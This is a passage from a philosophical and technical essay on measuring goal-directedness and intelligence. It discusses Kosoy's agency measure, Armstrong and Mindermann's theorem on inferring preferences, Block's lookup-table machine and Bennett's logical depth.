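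The same reasoning applies to the reward for copying a policy. Let *U* give reward only as long as the system has done exactly what *π* would do. If *π* has a cost of 1,500 and the extra instructions add 20, this goal has a cost of 1,520. The lowest-cost policy that earns the full reward is *π*, at 1,500, so the goal's cost exceeds the policy's by 20 even before one adds the prior. The goal therefore can't support any positive *g*.

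A commenter on Kosoy's proposal doubted that this could work. The commenter argued that any policy can be wrapped in a reward function in this way with very little overhead, and that any way of compressing the reward function would also compress the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived goal, which is why it doesn't count under her definition. Other goals can be far simpler than the policy, and a policy scores high if at least one such goal exists. Even the small overhead is very large by her standard, because she wants the goal to be much simpler than the policy, not slightly more complex.

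### A gap in how the definition counts beliefs

The beliefs attributed to a system can also be contrived. Kosoy measures the complexity of the beliefs *ζ* by their relative entropy from a standard prior *ζ*₀, written *D*(*ζ*₀‖*ζ*), where *ζ*₀ gives each environment program a weight proportional to 2^−*C*. This quantity is infinite if *ζ* assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability under *ζ*₀, so a system can't be certain that every departure from its policy leads to disaster. Kosoy says that encoding the policy in the prior therefore gains nothing.

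The formula still seems to allow it, because a system can be *almost* certain. Suppose *ζ* gives *ζ*₀ a weight of one in a billion and gives the rest to an invented world that sends random observations and ends all reward after any departure from *π*. The relative entropy is then at most log₂ 10^9 ≈ 30 bits, however long the description of the invented world is. A policy that departs from *π* in more than a few rare situations does worse, so nearly every policy that does as well as *π* is about as hard to find. The table of a million random actions would have a *g* close to a million.

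Kosoy's later version closes this gap by counting the full length of the prior's description, which includes the policy because the invented world contains it. The numbers in the rest of this section are calculated with the prior's description included in its complexity.

### How high the score can go

A brute-force planner sets an upper limit on *g*. Let *L* be the planner's length, let *T* be the number of steps it needs to find a policy that does as well as *π*, and let *c* be the price of doubling the precomputation time. If only length and precomputation time have a price, putting *ζ* and *U* into the planner gives a policy that costs at most about

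complexity of *ζ* + *C*(*U*) + *L* + *c* × log₂ *T*.

The planner does as well as *π*, so *g* can be at most *L* + *c* × log₂ *T*. In the example with *g* = 1,000, the planner could be 600 bits long and take 2^400 steps, with *c* = 1. If *c* were 0, the limit for any goal would again be the planner's length, 600.

The logarithm keeps the limit on *g* low even for very hard goals. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 bits in the rook-endgame generator encode the rules and the goal, and the other 2,000 encode the planner. With 10^8 steps of analysis, *g* for perfect play in the endgame is at most 2,027. For perfect play in all of chess, the same planner could work backward through the 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. At around 200,000 steps per position, this takes 10^50 steps, and the limit is 2,166. The two limits differ by only 7 percent, although a laptop can carry out the first analysis and no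 physical computer could carry out the second. A penalty of 100 bits per doubling, instead of 1, would raise the limits to 4,700 and 18,600, but the definition gives no reason to choose 100 over 1.

These are only upper limits, and a cleverer method of planning would lower them. To show that *g* is high, one must show that every program that does as well needs a lot of computation. Complexity theorists can rarely prove such claims about all programs, and Levin couldn't prove one for his search problems. So an observer can often show that a goal is easy to serve, but will usually have to assume that one is hard to serve.

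Kosoy also thinks that raising the penalties for computation lowers *g* by at most a constant. If so, a policy that looks very intelligent when the penalties are low would still look intelligent when they are high.

### A version that doesn't count time

Kosoy later noticed that she could avoid an empty definition without counting time. The limit above assumes that some program can calculate how well a policy does. If the system's beliefs are a version of Solomonoff's prior, no program can calculate this exactly, and a planner may fail to match the policy no matter how long it runs.

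In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research program, Kosoy builds the measure on Kolmogorov complexity alone. Xu and Rivera restate it as

*g*(*π*) = sup over *U* and *M* of [ min *K*(*π*′) − *K*(*U*, *M*) ],

where the minimum is over the policies that do at least as well as *π*. *M* is a universal computer, and Solomonoff's prior for that computer serves as the system's beliefs. Since *K*(*U*, *M*) includes the description of *M*, a prior that contains the policy is expensive.

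Kosoy says that in this version, *AIXI*, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward under Solomonoff's prior, has an infinite score. She adds that a policy a computer can run scores no more than its own complexity, up to a constant, but that such policies can have arbitrarily high scores. She suggests reading *g* as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

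Changing the universal computer used for *K* changes *g* by at most a constant. An older measure by Legg and Hutter, which averages a policy's reward over all computable environments, lacks this stability. Kosoy notes that for some choices of computer, the highest-scoring policy does the same thing forever because it expects any other action to lead to an inescapable hell. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that scoring very low on the Legg–Hutter measure is as hard as scoring very high, since inverting the rewards turns a policy that minimizes reward into one that maximizes it.

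Leaving out running time also creates a problem, which a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out. A program that searches for the best way to serve a goal can be very short, since it needs only the goal, a general search procedure and a number *n* that sets how thorough the search is. Even an enormous *n* can have a short description, because a fast-growing function such as Ackermann's, applied to a small number, gives a value far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. The policy is then only slightly longer than its goal, so *g* is low, even though the policy comes closer to the ideal agent as *n* grows. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she therefore expects the version without time to be only a toy model. A realistic version would count computation, as *C* does. The logarithm of such a huge running time is still huge, so the program's short description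 would no longer keep *g* low.

Another commenter suggested a different short program that would try all policies with a limited number of internal states and copy the best one. Kosoy answered that no program can measure performance exactly, because the expected utility depends on Solomonoff's prior. A program could approximate it using some bits of *Chaitin's constant*, a number that encodes which programs halt, but those bits would make the program longer. The version without time therefore rewards a policy for information that no short program can compute. It gives no credit for computation that takes a very long time but eventually finishes, such as planning in chess or go.

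### Kosoy's conjectures

Kosoy proposed several conjectures with the original definition. One is that intelligence rarely arises by chance. If a randomized procedure costs *C*, the average *g* of the policies it produces should be at most proportional to *C*. This would distinguish *g* from plain complexity, since a million coin tosses almost certainly produce a string with a complexity of nearly a million bits. She also asked for a proof that policies exist at every level of *g*, and how hard it is to calculate *g* from a policy.

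The conjecture Kosoy considered most important is that intelligent systems have well-defined goals. Under this conjecture, if a policy scores high for two pairs of goal and prior, the best policy for the second pair should do almost as well on the first goal as the best policy for the first pair. An observer could then serve any high-scoring goal without doing much harm by the standards of another. Later in the same discussion, Kosoy wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, though an alternative version might work.

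In 2023 Kosoy proposed a narrower version. If the same policy is ideal for two computable goals under the same beliefs, the goals should be rescaled versions of each other near any given history. A commenter asked whether one could change a goal far from anything the policy does. Kosoy replied that this made the conjecture as stated "obviously false", because the policy remains ideal if the goal's value is set to zero after some action that the policy never takes. She added a note to the text saying that the conjecture was false as stated but that other versions might still be true.

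Another counterexample, which doesn't depend on untried actions, uses two goals that both reward an unbroken run of one observation but score its length on different scales. Under a prior in which one action makes the run likely, always taking that action is the best policy for both goals. This policy is very simple, so its *g* is low, and the example doesn't refute a conjecture limited to policies with high *g*. The commenter suspected that the problem would persist for those policies but found it hard to construct an example.

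If a system never opens a door, and its behavior is consistent with any goal about what lies behind it, an observer can't learn from that behavior how to help the system there. An observer who only wants to help with what the system already does may not need to know.

### Why simplicity doesn't single out the true goal

Kosoy developed her view partly in opposition to Armstrong and Mindermann, who describe an observer who knows a person's whole policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

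Without a preference for simplicity, the observer learns nothing about the reward, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a robot meant to help does, there is some reward function, consistent with everything it knows, for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

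Their main theorem adds the preference for simplicity. The proof takes the simplest pair that produces the policy *π*, whatever that pair is, and builds a useless one from it:

1. Run the planner on the reward function. This gives a program for *π* that is only a few bits longer than the pair.
2. Wrap this program in a planner that ignores its input and always returns *π*.
3. Add a reward function that is zero everywhere.

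The new pair, a planner that copies the policy and an empty goal, is at most a few bits longer than the simplest pair, so the true pair can't be simpler than this useless one by more than those few bits. The theorem assumes a programming language in which operations like wrapping a program are short, as they are in any ordinary language.

They also argue that the true pair is much longer than the useless one, because a planner that reproduces a person's mistakes has to specify them precisely. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people are willing to pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the planner has to contain the size of the effect for each. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational, so you can't tell from a policy alone how to divide it into goals and mistakes. They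 support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it.

### What a time price changes

The theorem still holds with a penalty for running time, but the penalty affects rival pairs differently. Suppose a person's goal, world model and planner together take 1,100 bits and run for 2^60 steps, while a list of reflexes produces the same policy with 1,130 bits and about 1,000 steps. Suppose also that wrapping a program or reversing a sign takes 10 bits.

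| Pair | Length only | One bit per doubling of time | One bit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True planner and true goal | 1,100 | 1,160 | about 10^18 |
| Planner that copies the policy, no goal | 1,110 | 1,150 | about 2,100 |
| Reversed planner and reversed goal | 1,110 | 1,170 | about 10^18 |

When computation time isn't counted, the copying planner contains the true planner and is 10 bits longer. When time is counted, the copying planner can contain the reflexes instead, which gives it the lowest total of the three. Counting time therefore separates copying from planning, but it also strengthens the preference for copying if we choose the pair with the lowest total.

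Kosoy avoids this by not looking for the lowest-cost pair. If the goal is zero everywhere, every policy does as well as *π*, including one that always does the same thing and costs 30. The lowest-cost policy that does as well as *π* then costs less than the goal and the prior, so *g* isn't positive. For the true goal, including time in the cost raises the cost of the lowest-cost policy that does as well as *π*, up to the cost of the reflexes, and so raises *g*. Long planning time therefore counts in favor of the true goal here, although it counts against the true pair in the table.

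The reversed pair is the human version of the thermostat whose goal is an uncomfortable room. Finding the worst action for the reversed goal takes as long as finding the best action for the true one, so penalizing computation cannot distinguish the two pairs. Kosoy's definition still rules out the reversed goal. A policy that is best for *U* is the worst possible for −*U*, so every policy does at least as well for −*U*, and some of those policies are very easy to find.

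Kosoy's proposal relies on the requirement that a system be good at achieving its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about what counts as reasonable that can't be learned from observation. They think we usually agree about what others want because we share such assumptions. Kosoy builds the assumption into the definition of having a goal. This seems sensible, but it means that she hasn't derived preferences from behavior and simplicity alone, which the theorem rules out. Other measures use different criteria. Under the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), a policy that minimizes a utility function can be as goal-directed as one that maximizes it.

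The assumption is also less helpful with ordinary mistakes. Suppose a shopper wants good value but overpays after seeing a high number, and the prior costs 200. The goal "good value" costs 300, and the least costly policy that matches the shopper's results costs 1,400, so *g* is 900. A goal that treats the overpaying as a preference costs 350. The shopper does better by this goal, and the least costly policy that does as well costs 1,500, so *g* is 950. Kosoy's measure would then classify the mistake as something the shopper wants.

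This matters because Kosoy hopes to use the measure in an AI system that infers a person's goal from their policy and pursues it better than the person does, as she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. One critic objected that her conjecture about well-defined goals wouldn't allow anyone to infer the goal. She replied that the aim is to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal, and that copying the policy is enough if it is already the best one. But an AI that copied a shopper who overpays would overpay too. In the 2023 text, she recognizes that the goal is likely to be certain only as *g* approaches infinity, where the policy can't be improved, and that for any finite *g*, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

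### Later formal work

Xu and Rivera compared their own measure with Kosoy's and noted that hers requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal computers. Theirs is easier to estimate. It measures how much more likely a policy is to result from drawing a random reward function and following the best policy for it than from picking actions at random. In place of short goals, it uses *sparse* ones, which give rewards in only a few situations. It ignores running time, so a goal that is easy to serve and one that is hard to serve can count the same.

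Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate this ratio. In small random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stays in the same state forever, which goal-directed policies did less often. The results on a taxi-driving game were inconclusive. When they changed 70 to 80 of the taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated it about as goal-directed as before.

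*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a quantity that resembles the policy side of Kosoy's comparison. It is the length of the shortest additional input that a system needs to reach a given level of performance within a fixed limit on work. The measure uses this limit in place of Kosoy's penalty on time, and it takes into account what the system has already stored. For perfect play in the rook endgame, a computer that already holds the full table needs almost no further input, while one with an empty memory needs the generator or a table, depending on the limit. The paper applies the measure to agents that build up resources for later decisions, where the goal is given in advance.

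## Block's lookup table: does a fast copy of an intelligent system have goals?

Kosoy's measure depends only on a system's policy, and the method of Orseau and colleagues depends only on its trajectory. Two systems that behave identically therefore get the same score, however different they are inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behavior alone doesn't determine whether a system is intelligent. The machine looks up every reply in an enormous table, so it is also an extreme example of a program that has a long description but runs fast.

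### The machine

Block's target was a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He improved the definition before attacking it. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and required only that the replies be sensible, allowing for the sake of argument that a behaviorist could define "sensible". He also required only a capacity to reply sensibly, because people who are paralyzed or pretend to be stupid are still intelligent. On the improved definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

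He opposed this view with *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could be alike in everything they do, and in everything they would have done if people had said other things to them, and only one of them might be intelligent.

Block starts with every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of these series is finite. A large team of programmers picks out the ones that read as conversations in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second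 sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is over.

In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, writing one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each possible response to that, and so on. The machine follows the branch that matches what the judge types, so it doesn't have to search the whole tape.

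Block needs the table to be complete because the definition covers remarks that the judge could have made but didn't. A machine that only happened to have good answers to the questions it was asked would not meet the definition, but this one has a sensible reply ready for any remark. He admits that he hasn't quite shown that the machine could match a real person, but says that the programmers could work out the replies from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) adapts this into a robot with a table of how someone called Val would respond to any sounds she heard. Behavioral tests couldn't distinguish the robot's mechanism from a normal brain.

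Block also extends the argument from typing to all behavior. Martians whose eyes sent a series of black-and-white dot pictures to their brains could still be intelligent, and there are only finitely many such series of a given length. A robot could therefore have a table covering everything it might see.

He concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", that its apparent intelligence belongs to its programmers, and that psychologism is true.

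Others had described such a table before Block. In an introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes a 1956 passage in which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy describe a machine that looks up its response to every possible input, including the past history, in a "dictionary". They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our usual idea of thinking. Copeland replies that Turing never offered a definition. Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the test thinks, and Copeland argues that a machine that couldn't exist in our world doesn't refute this. Copeland also recalls a 1952 discussion in which Max Newman said that a routine for analyzing every variation of chess would be easy to write but would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing answered that this "time factor" was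 the real technical difficulty.

### Block's answers to his critics

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and guesses that 10^15 of them make sense. At 100 sentences an hour, there are 10^1,500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, so one imaginary counterexample refutes it. He adds that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, because its tapes could then fit into a space the size of a head.

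Block rejects another objection, that the intelligence of any machine would belong to its programmers. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would work out its own replies, so its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. But if the table machine makes a pun, a programmer thought of that pun and recorded it for that conversation.

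Block also denies that he is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. We would stop thinking Jones was a chess genius once we learned his method, because we already accept that good performance can be misleading.

Block denies that his view is prejudiced against minds unlike ours, since psychologism excludes only some kinds of processing. Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked differently would still be intelligent. The table machine is not intelligent because its processing lacks "richness", which Block connects with general principles of learning and problem solving. He says he wishes he could explain richness better, but that he needs only a clear case of processing that lacks it.

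In one of his objections, Dennett suggested that intelligence requires producing sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. Block answers that this condition is about internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, some version of the table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion entirely, people might fail, since our methods may also work only for problems of limited size.

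Block then imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so the amount of computation doesn't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. He thinks this computer isn't intelligent either, though he admits that he doesn't fully argue for this. Unlike the table, it stores relatively little and computes an enormous amount for each reply, so a rule against large tables wouldn't exclude it.

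### How large the table would be

The table's size depends on what the judge may type. Suppose that the judge sends 50 messages in an hour and that the programmers use the tree version, with one reply for each position. Only the judge's messages then multiply the number of positions. If there are *m* possible messages at each turn, the table needs about *m*^50 entries:

| What the judge may type at each turn | Possible messages | Entries for one hour |
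|---|---|---|
| Meaningful 20-word sentences (Block's guess) | 10^15 | 10^750 |
| Grammatical 20-word sentences | 10^30 | 10^1,500 |
| Any 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10^80 | 10^4,000 |
| Up to 500 characters, mostly common words | 10^367 | 10^18,350 |

The last row uses an estimate by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He gives the total as 10^17,500, which is slightly too low for his own figures. His estimate is probably too high for an hour, since a judge who used the full 85 words each time would have to type about 70 words a minute without a break. But even the smallest table is far too large to build. McDermott puts the volume of the observable universe at 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, where a Planck length is about 10^−35 meters. If each entry took up only one cubic Planck length, a table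 with 10^750 entries would still need more than 10^564 universes.

Looking up a reply in this table wouldn't be fast either. The table would be about 10^215 meters across, so light would take more than 10^206 seconds to cross it, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The lookup is fast only if we count reaching any part of the memory as one step or a few steps, as computer scientists usually do.

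Block hoped that tricks could shrink the table without making the machine any smarter, but McDermott disagrees. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name he might have given. A program that stores the name and inserts it later needs only one set, but it keeps track of a fact. McDermott thinks that small tricks like this would hardly shrink the table, and that a large reduction would require solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a topic. Shortening the table would, in effect, put back the processing it was supposed to replace.

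### Why exponential growth matters

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), used the same table to argue against Roger Penrose, who held that human mathematicians can do things that no computer can. People usually decide that someone is conscious after a short exchange, and Aaronson assumes that 10^20 bits are always enough. A finite table could contain a reply to every possible exchange of this length, so nothing in computability theory rules out a computer passing the Turing test.

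Penrose could have replied that the table needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and speculated that the same is true of every program that passes the test, so that no computer in our universe could simulate a person. Aaronson considers this speculation coherent but sees no compelling evidence for it. Even if it were true, he sees little hope of proving it with current mathematics, since complexity theorists can't prove much simpler claims. In a footnote, he credits Gil Kalai with another possibility, that an efficient program exists but would take exponential resources to find.

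Block's argument needs only a logically possible machine, but storage limits matter to anyone who observes a real system. Aaronson estimates that a brain has about 10^14 synapses. If each stores ten bits, which is my assumption, a brain could store 10^15 bits. If a 20-word reply takes 280 bits, that is room for fewer than 4 × 10^12 replies, but Block's guess gives 10^15 possible opening messages. So a system this size that can reply sensibly to any opening must compute many of its replies, even if it computes only that several messages call for the same answer.

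Language models are far too small to contain such a table, but they could work similarly by reproducing patterns from their training data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reviews the evidence and concludes, with some qualifications, that they do more than this.

We can also treat the condition on size as a matter of degree, so that we don't need to answer Block's question of whether a system avoids the explosion or only postpones it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) scores a system by dividing the logarithm of the number of different responses it can give by the size of its mechanism. Its example is a table for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The table has 10^400 entries, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 1,300, so the table's score is practically zero. Block would probably point out that this measure also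 depends on what is inside the system.

### The table as an optimized program

McDermott thinks the table might be intelligent after all. He assumes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, at least apart from conscious experience, and that this program would be intelligent if she is. The program reads a message, works out a reply using what it knows, updates its knowledge and waits for the next message. McDermott then transforms it in steps that never change its replies:

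1. Add a countdown, so that the program stops after an hour.
2. After the instruction to read a message, add a separate branch for every message that the judge could type.
3. Within each branch, the message and the program's knowledge are now fixed. Work out the reply in advance and replace all the reasoning with an instruction to print it. If the program needs a random number, draw it now.
4. Do the same for the next message in every branch, until no branch has any time left.
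5. Rearrange the nested branches into one long list, which is equivalent to Block's table.

At the start, the program might store the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. By the end, it no longer stores this fact separately, but "Herb" appears in a huge number of prepared replies. McDermott asks at what step the program stopped being intelligent and finds no plausible answer. Programs called compilers routinely make smaller changes of the same kind to speed up ordinary software, and nobody thinks these changes alter what a program is doing.

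However, the absence of a sharp boundary is weak evidence, because intelligence could disappear gradually, as a heap of sand can disappear one grain at a time. Each time someone works out a reply in advance, the program has less to do during the conversation, and by the last step it does almost nothing.

McDermott's argument also conflicts with a rule he sets earlier in the same paper. He refuses to count a table that actors have filled by imagining every conversation because, he says, it only transmits the actors' thoughts after a delay, however long the delay. But filling in a reply in advance requires the work that the Aunt Bertha program would have done to find it. By his own reasoning, the finished table then seems to transmit that program's thoughts after a delay. McDermott says that the transformations are mindless, which is true of the rules for carrying them out, but those rules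 are applied to a program that he assumes has a mind.

His argument does show that we can describe the table as if it had the program's states, because each position in the table corresponds to the state the program would be in at that point in the conversation. For example, we can correctly predict what the table will print next by saying that, at a certain position, it "remembers" the judge asking it three arithmetic problems.

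### Whether the behavior is already deficient

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior, not the nature of its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviorism, and agrees with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

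An observer could notice some of the machine's limits. If the programmers finished the tapes last year, its replies can't draw on this year's news. It can't continue after the hour is over. In the tree version, two judges who type the same messages get identical replies, and McDermott points out that they could discover this by comparing their conversations.

A larger table could remove any one of these limits. Block says that the programmers could update the tapes, or have the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. McDermott suggests treating several interviews as one long conversation, so that the table also covers a judge who comes back. The machine would still fail at some length of conversation, but Block answers that people also die before finishing a 500-year conversation. One might reply that a person with unlimited life and memory could go on, but explaining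 this requires describing the person's mental mechanisms, which behaviorists want to avoid. Ben-Yami's objection therefore seems strong against any particular table but weaker against the claim that, for any fixed test, some table would pass.

### From intelligence to goals

Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. He never asks whether his machine has goals. He says in a footnote that it has no mental states, which suggests that it has no desires either. But people also attribute goals to thermostats and chess programs without claiming that they think. Applying his example to goals therefore extends his argument, and one could agree that the machine doesn't think but still hold that it has goals.

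Suppose a program tries to persuade the judge to lend it money. It has a model of how people react, and it plans each reply to make a loan more likely. Somebody runs it on every possible conversation and records the replies in a table. Whatever the judge says, the table's replies lead toward a loan as skillfully as the program's would.

The contents of the table are the program's policy, written out in full. Suppose the program has 10^15 bits and takes 10^16 steps per reply, and the table has 10^750 entries. A short additional program could run it on all the conversations and print the table, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the table is at most slightly more than 10^15 bits. Filling in the table would take 10^766 steps, but under *Kt* this adds only about 2,545 bits. If no such program existed, the table could be as complex as it is large. Here are the figures for the two machines:

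| | Program | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the mechanism | 10^15 bits | about 3 × 10^752 bits |
| Steps to find one reply | 10^16 | a few thousand |
| *K* of the policy | at most about 10^15 bits | the same |
| *Kt* of the policy | at most about 10^15 bits | the same |

*K*, *Kt* and KT all use the best program for producing an object, whatever program actually produced it. Applied to a policy, they measure the complexity of the behavior, not the size of the mechanism. A high penalty on computation time can change which description of the policy is best, but the same description is still best for both machines.

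An observer can tell the machines apart only by measuring their mechanisms. The table is about 10^737 times as large as the program and does far less computation per reply. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes that lookup tables in general replace computation with memory, as a person does when recalling a memorized result.

### Where the goal is

A behaviorist would say that the table has the same goal as the program. Both would try to get the judge's money in every conversation possible within the hour, so the judge has the same reason to be careful with either. "It wants a loan" also predicts the table's replies much better than anything a person could learn by reading its entries. The methods of Orseau and colleagues and of Kosoy give this answer because they consider only behavior. Dennett's early account does too, because on that account whether a system has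 a goal depends on whether the goal helps someone predict the system. But he later suggested to Block that an intelligent system must avoid exponential search, and this condition would exclude the table if he applied it to goals as well.

A mechanist would say the table has no goal, because nothing inside it represents a loan or chooses replies that lead to one. Block takes this position on intelligence. The best reason to extend it to goals is that the two machines react differently to changes. If someone edits the program's goal from getting a loan to getting a job, its replies change in almost every conversation. To change the table in the same way, they would have to rewrite almost every entry. The machines also differ in situations the table doesn't cover. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13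 × 12, whereas a procedure for multiplying can compute it.

However, looking inside a system doesn't always support the mechanist. Biehl and Virgo's test requires only that the internal states can be consistently read as beliefs under which the system's actions are best. The table's internal state is its position in the tree, and we can assign each position the beliefs the program would have at that point, as McDermott does with Aunt Bertha's memories. So if the program passes the test, the table seems to pass it too, at least until the hour ends. To exclude the table, a mechanist needs a further requirement, such as that the mechanism be reasonably small or that changing one part of it change the whole policy.

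According to the historical answer, the goal belongs to whatever filled the table. Block's remark that the machine's intelligence is that of its programmers suggests this answer. McDermott quotes a similar argument from 1971 by Richard Purtill, who said that if a programmer writes all the answers in advance, the judge is comparing two sets of human answers. Kenton and colleagues come close to this view when they say that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself but is one together with its designers. The best argument for the historical answer is that it explains why so many separate entries lead toward a loan. If the program that filled the table had had the goal of getting a job, the table would contain different replies.

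But the historical answer is incomplete, because the same table could in principle come about by accident. Block says the accidental machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. So although he traces the machine's cleverness to its programmers, he denies it intelligence because of its mechanism. The accidental table is a problem for the historical view of goals, which implies that it has no goal even though it would take the judge's money just as reliably. A table's history explains why it contains these replies, but someone who already has the table can predict the next one without knowing that history.

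Real tables don't always fit one of these answers. The goal of mating quickly shaped the numbers in the compact table for the rook endgame, but the player still has to choose the move that leads to the lowest number. White would delay checkmate by choosing the highest number from the same table. Part of the goal is therefore in the precomputation and part is in the rule the player applies at every move, whereas Block's table contains only the replies.

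## An almanac and a table of best moves: does long computation reveal an optimizer?

A table's history explains why its entries serve a goal, but an observer often has only the table, which sometimes contains evidence of that history. The rules of chess fit on a page, but deriving a long list of perfect endgame moves from them takes a great deal of computation. Anyone who finds such a list can conclude that someone or something did that computation. In the 1980s Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, formalized this kind of inference by defining a measure of the computation required, which he called *logical depth*. If depth were a reliable sign of an optimizer, an observer could recognize optimizers by what they produce.

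### Time and significance

Bennett assumes that the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, so that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* makes this precise by defining an object as *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than *d* steps is compressible by at least *s* bits. A program is compressible by *s* bits if another program, *s* bits shorter, prints the first one. Bennett counts those bits as ad hoc assumptions, because the program simply contains them and a shorter explanation would derive them.

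Suppose that only three programs print a certain string of 10,000 bits:

| Program | Length | Running time | Compressible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 1,000 bits | 2^40 steps | 0 bits |
| Calculation with a hint | 1,030 bits | 2^25 steps | 30 bits |
| Printout | 10,010 bits | 10,000 steps | 9,010 bits |

The hint is a 30-bit intermediate result that the full calculation computes. Someone with the full calculation can run it, note the hint and write the program that contains it. So 1,000 bits are enough to specify the program with the hint, apart from a small overhead that the table ignores. They are enough to specify the printout for the same reason.

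The string is 2^40-deep with 30 bits of significance, because both of the faster programs are compressible by at least 30 bits. An observer who requires 31 bits can no longer dismiss the program with the hint, so for her the string is only 2^25-deep, and this holds up to 9,010 bits. If she requires more, she can no longer dismiss the printout either, and the depth falls to 10,000 steps.

Without *s*, a program that just copies out the string would always be acceptable, so no string could be deeper than the time that copying takes. Accepting only the shortest program would also work badly, because a program one bit longer might run a trillion times faster, and switching to another universal computer could change which of the two is shorter. The significance level gives the observer a margin, but she still has to state which margin she chose. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical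 Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, prove that there is an infinite sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function at suitable significance levels, but becomes computable when each level is raised by one bit.

We can define significance equivalently using the random typing behind Solomonoff's prior. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett calls a string *t*-deep with *b* bits of confidence if programs that finish within *t* steps contribute less than a 2^−*b* share of the string's total probability. In the example, random typing produces the program with the hint with probability 2^−1030 and the full calculation with probability 2^−1000. The fast programs' share is about 2^−30, so a quick origin is about as believable as a fair coin landing tails 30 times in a row.

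Bennett sees it as an advantage that depth sets no "arbitrary rate of exchange" between the amount of computation and the strength of the evidence for it. Levin complexity combines the two into one number by adding a program's length in bits to the number of doublings in its running time. Depth keeps them separate and treats a program's slowness as information about the object's past, while speed priors count slowness against the program. An observer who starts with a speed prior is therefore much less ready than Bennett to believe that an object has a long history.

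Strings at both extremes of Kolmogorov complexity are shallow. A short loop quickly prints a million zeros, and a program that contains the results of a million coin tosses can also print them quickly. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π, because the short program for them has to calculate the first million before it reaches them. He adds that nobody has proved these digits to be deep, since an equally short program might be faster.

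Depth also depends more than *K* does on the choice of universal computer. One machine may need *t*² + 4*t* + 23 steps to do what another does in *t*, so only large differences in running time mean much. Bennett said that for the definition to work well, a string must be longer than the programs with which one simple universal computer simulates another, which are typically a few thousand bits long. The 80 bits of White's moves in one rook endgame are too few to show anything.

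### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He calls this the *slow growth law*.

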